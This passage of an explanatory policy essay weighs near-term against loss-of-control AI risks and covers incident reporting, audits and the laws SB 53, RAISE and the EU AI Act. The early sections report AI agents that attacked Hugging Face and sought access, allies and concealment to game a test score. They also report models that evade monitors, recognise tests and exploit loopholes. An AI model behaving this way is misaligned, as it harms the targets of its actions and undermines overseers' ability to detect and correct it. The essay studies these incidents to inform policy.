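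The other reading is that these incidents are early forms of a larger failure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, that behaviour undermining human control is an early warning of loss of control. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so the two readings are partly compatible.

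The theory that worries long-term advocates is that access, allies and concealment are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system could seek them without wanting power for its own sake. The agents at OpenAI sought all three to get a test score, so it is not very reassuring that they only wanted to pass a test. A sceptic could better argue that the agents' goal ended with the task. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply when many of the agents' runs ended, and none of the published evidence shows an agent trying to keep its access for later. But if companies give agents tasks that last for months, an agent could have reason to keep its access for that long.

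Small failures came before larger ones at both companies. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the company admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier reports, including a model that justified price-fixing in a simulated business, but its pre-release tests did not reveal anything this severe. When about one task in seven gets a minor flag, as with Astra, developers can't tell which small failures to act on just from knowing that they come first. The pattern also doesn't show that failures will keep growing until they are catastrophic.

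### What each reading predicts

If these are ordinary faults, fixing a cause should also help in situations the company never tested. If they are early forms of a larger failure, training may mostly teach a model to avoid the specific actions that testers penalise, and a more capable model may do more damage elsewhere. The invented figures below show how the two possibilities would differ over three generations of models.

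| Severe actions per million tasks | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations the company has trained against, on either reading | 1,200 | 600 | 300 |
| New situations, if these are ordinary faults | 1,200 | 700 | 400 |
| New situations, if they are early forms of a larger failure | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,300 |

The first row alone isn't enough to tell the readings apart. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's results already look like "whack-a-mole". In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never took the bait and Sol usually did, but in more realistic workplace tests the improvement was only two- or threefold. This gap is a reason for caution about the first result, but a twofold improvement across 54,218 varied coding tasks is more than a patch for one kind of attack would produce.

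If the ordinary-fault reading is right, severe misbehaviour should also fall at least as fast as minor misbehaviour. Between Sol and Astra, severe misbehaviour fell by 53% and minor misbehaviour by 30%. But one comparison between two models from one company is a weak test, and the previous generation had got worse.

A harder problem is that some people would also worry about a falling rate. In June METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Yet in March METR (2026) had counted weeks of public use without major incidents as evidence that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. If both more and fewer incidents raised the estimate of danger, no record could lower it. Researchers could resolve this by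 measuring how much misbehaviour the companies' monitors miss.

### A record that could test them

A useful record would cover every major developer and report:

- severe actions per million tasks for each generation of models, with old and new models redoing the same tasks
- separate rates for new situations, which outsiders design and companies don't see in advance
- severity grades from outsiders who don't know which model they are judging
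- whether each action served the assigned task or some goal beyond it
- the results of searching a random sample of transcripts that the company's monitor did not flag

The last item deals with METR's worry. Suppose a monitor flags 600 severe actions per million tasks, and outsiders find 20 more in 100,000 unflagged transcripts. That implies the monitor missed about 200 per million, for a total of about 800. If the monitor flags only 300 for the next model but outsiders find 60 in a sample of the same size, the total is about 900. The published rate would have halved even though misbehaviour had increased.

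Estimating how often the worst cases occur requires a large sample. OpenAI found no level 4 action in 54,218 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 55 per million. Showing that the rate is below one per million would take about three million tasks with no such action.

Outside investigators would also need more access than they usually get. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks they need, among other things, to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes checking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its four incidents, with access to transcripts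 from outside the period when they happened.

A sceptic should give loss of control a higher priority if rates in new situations stayed flat or rose over two or three generations, and a much higher one if agents began to keep access or resources after their tasks had ended. Long-term advocates would have less reason to put loss of control ahead of misuse if rates fell in new situations and the searches found little that monitors had missed. Near-term advocates would want the record either way, because an agent that deletes a customer's data or invents test results does harm today.

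## Making policy before the evidence is complete

Legislatures will vote on AI bills in 2027, before researchers have finished most of the studies that could narrow these disagreements. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

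Earlier examples show both dangers. Hacking rules based on the trial of chatbots and novices would have been out of date within weeks, and the testing law that took three years would have come into force 11 months too late.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If a government postponed its decision for a year, it might have more test results, but they might be less reliable.

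### How much proof a law needs

Opponents of regulation have demanded proof from advocates of action on both near-term and long-term AI risks. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down and to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem".

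In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof favours delay, partly because companies influence what evidence exists. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Companies also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

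Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still associate that group with worse words and ideas. A record without accidents is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, a record consistent with a true failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

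Casper and colleagues chose their cases with hindsight. The alarm was justified in all of them (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change), so the comparison can't show how often alarms are justified. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, whose 2024 article is the main target, also called for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the ties don't make its argument wrong.

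Casper and colleagues accept part of the argument. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document their tests. They think limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to pass process rules, because these produce evidence.

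The standard of proof for a rule should depend on the rule's cost, as an invented example shows. Suppose a suspected danger, if real, would cause $20 billion of damage in the coming year. Banning the release of certain models would prevent the damage but cost $5 billion in lost products, so the ban is worthwhile only if the danger has more than a 25% chance of being real. A duty to report test results would cost $50 million and, if the danger is real, let the legislature impose the ban in time, saving $15 billion after the ban's cost. The duty is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 300. Two people who put the chance at 20% and 1% would both reject the ban for now, but both should support the reporting duty.

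### Laws that produce evidence

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. It recommends policies that generate evidence, including published safety information, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful events. Bommasani, whose 2024 article was the main one Casper and colleagues criticised, now recommends much the same laws as they do.

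In September 2025 Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, a narrower successor to the vetoed bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents it as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

Critics can reply that this arrangement relies heavily on trust and includes little verification. SB 53 left out the third-party audits in the vetoed bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The experts also move between roles. One of Ziosi's co-writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California agency that receives companies' reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Ziosi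 and colleagues agree that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents, and regard SB 53 as a first step.

A deeper objection is that gathering evidence can become a way to delay action. A legislature could collect reports for years without deciding which finding would justify a stricter rule.

### Separating ignorance from chance

People who argue about standards of proof usually state a risk as a single probability. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, that a single probability represents randomness better than ignorance, and that ignorance is the main problem with catastrophic AI risk.

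Lohn gives the example of a person who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The person could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three sides they have seen has a star. Their Belief, in the technical sense of how strongly the evidence supports a claim, is only 1/6, because they have evidence of a star on one side in six. Plausibility, the share that the evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6, because only two sides are known to have no star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

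An expert's view can then be written as three numbers that add up to one: the case for catastrophe (C), the case against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and:

probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, in which the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was about 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. The table gives one pair of views that would produce those forecasts. The last row adds a hypothetical study that moves 0.01 from ignorance to the case for catastrophe.

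| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Case for catastrophe | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Case against catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability after the new study | 2.1% | 87.5% |

Here the two groups agree on the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. The new study would take the sceptics just past 2%, the point at which the regulator's two advisers would choose work on catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups really think this way. Nobody asked them the extra questions, and their arguments suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for catastrophe.

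The method also has problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn concedes that such rules can give strange results, and that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. The numbers also don't determine what an official should do. In the table, the concerned group's Belief is 0.05% and its Plausibility is 99.85%, which leaves almost every option open.

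Lohn proposes that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. The answers would help officials decide whether to wait for more research. If a forecast of 25% came from plentiful evidence, another year of research would probably change it little, and officials might as well decide now. If it came from almost no evidence, a reporting law or a large study could change it a great deal. A lack of evidence doesn't justify complacency, though, and Lohn thinks that high Plausibility could justify more aggressive policy.

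### What each kind of law reveals

Incident reporting shows that an incident happened, when it happened, and which company's model was involved. Like the incident databases, it can't show the rate of incidents, and it covers only what companies notice. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The legal definition matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death or injury, or harm from an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might not qualify, since the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring program. A biased hiring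 tool would not qualify, and a chatbot's bad reply to a suicidal teenager rarely would.

Published risk assessments show which dangers a company tested for, what it found and whether outsiders took part. Without a duty to publish them, companies have a reason to keep quiet about dangers even internally. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opposing lawyer. They propose letting courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that a thin assessment would count against it. But the company still chooses the tests, and it can redact trade secrets and security details, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. SB 53 requires companies to describe the kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

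Outside researchers can look for problems that a company didn't think of or didn't want to find. Testing safeguards often means getting round them, which can break the company's terms of use and lead to a ban or a lawsuit. A legal "safe harbour" protects researchers who do this in good faith and report what they find. Bommasani and colleagues recommended one, but SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and doesn't give anyone a right to test.

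Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knew and left out of its reports. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

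Evaluators inside a company can see unreleased models, full transcripts and the tests the company chose not to publish. Until recently, this access depended on the company's goodwill. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A draft federal bill released in June by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further by having licensed auditors check the companies every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The companies would hire the auditors themselves, which could make them reluctant to report bad news.

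A cautious release can produce evidence about harms to users. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, with a gradual rollout like that of a new medicine. If a company first gave a new chatbot to a random tenth of its users, researchers could compare the rate of crisis conversations in that group with the rate among other users before the full release.

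### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU AI Act covers both the most capable general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which copies much of SB 53, cover only frontier models. Both laws define these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its starting date.

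| | EU AI Act (most capable models) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Risk assessment | Developers test models, reduce serious risks and keep records for regulators | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of the risks of each new model | Same as SB 53, but the framework must be detailed |
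| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | Protects staff who work on safety incidents | No section on whistleblowers |
| Official summary of incidents for lawmakers | | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2028 |

Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could give governments early warning that AI is speeding up its own development. The summaries and the individual incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, so outside researchers will see only the yearly totals.

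The laws won't produce equally good evidence about every problem. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses, so those for hiring and credit-scoring software now start on 2 December 2027. The state laws address catastrophic risk. By 2028, officials may therefore have three years of records on frontier models and hardly any on lending software. Ranking the two problems by the number of official records would repeat the mistake that Casper and colleagues warn about. People who prioritise near-term harms have good reason to ask for reporting duties on those harms before that gap opens.

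California may soon ask for more. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published proposals for new legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

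### Agreeing on the response in advance

An advance commitment links a response to a result before anyone knows the result. It needs a measurement, a threshold, a response and someone to judge whether the result crosses the threshold. AI companies already make such commitments. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. SB 53 makes these commitments partly binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses the thresholds, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

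Legislatures can use the same idea to address both sides of the evidence dilemma. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, which limits the damage from acting too early. The auditing duties in the June federal draft and its freeze on state laws about how companies build AI would both expire after three years. Under a trigger clause, a rule that has already passed takes effect only when a named result occurs. If Congress had already passed the testing law in the earlier example with such a clause, the duty to test could begin within months of the first warning sign, instead of three years later.

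Advocates of near-term and long-term priorities could make a commitment to each other. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, who can either audit hiring and lending software or investigate AI agents that act against instructions. The advocates can't agree on which matters more, so they start with five inspectors on each. They do agree to measure how often models misbehave severely in new situations. Outside testers run one model from 2026 and one from 2027 on the same 100,000 tasks, and check how much misbehaviour the companies' monitors miss.

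The near-term advocate would give up three inspectors if the rate didn't fall. The long-term advocate would give up three if the rate fell by at least half and the monitors caught at least 90% of severe cases.

| Result in December 2027 | Inspectors for AI agents | Inspectors for hiring and lending |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour stays level or rises | 8 | 2 |
| It falls by less than half, or monitors miss too much | 5 | 5 |
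| It falls by at least half, and monitors catch 90% | 2 | 8 |
| A company withholds its transcripts | 8, with the company paying for three extra | 5 |

The rule in the last row stops companies from benefiting when they block the measurement, without taking inspectors away from lending to punish an AI company. New York's law will likewise charge large developers for its administrative costs.

The test is large enough to be useful. If the 2026 model misbehaved severely in 100 of the 100,000 tasks and the 2027 model in 50, the estimated fall would be 50%, with a margin of error from about 30% to 64%. That range excludes zero but leaves some doubt about whether the rate really halved. The advocates would need to agree beforehand whether the estimate alone decides the matter or the whole margin has to clear the threshold.

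They would also need a judge whom both trust. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has no established way of reaching scientific consensus. He proposes learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose working groups discuss disagreements instead of voting, use fixed terms for likelihood, and record dissent. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem. For ten inspectors, a three-person panel would be enough, with each advocate choosing one member and those two choosing the third.

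A commitment like this makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result. Without one, a long-term advocate could treat a fall in misbehaviour as a sign that models had learned to hide it, and a near-term advocate could treat a rise as a sign that the tests were unrealistic. Some people will refuse to take part because they think the regulator owes help to the victims of a biased lender, however AI agents behave. Their refusal would at least show that the disagreement is about values, so more tests of AI agents won't settle it.
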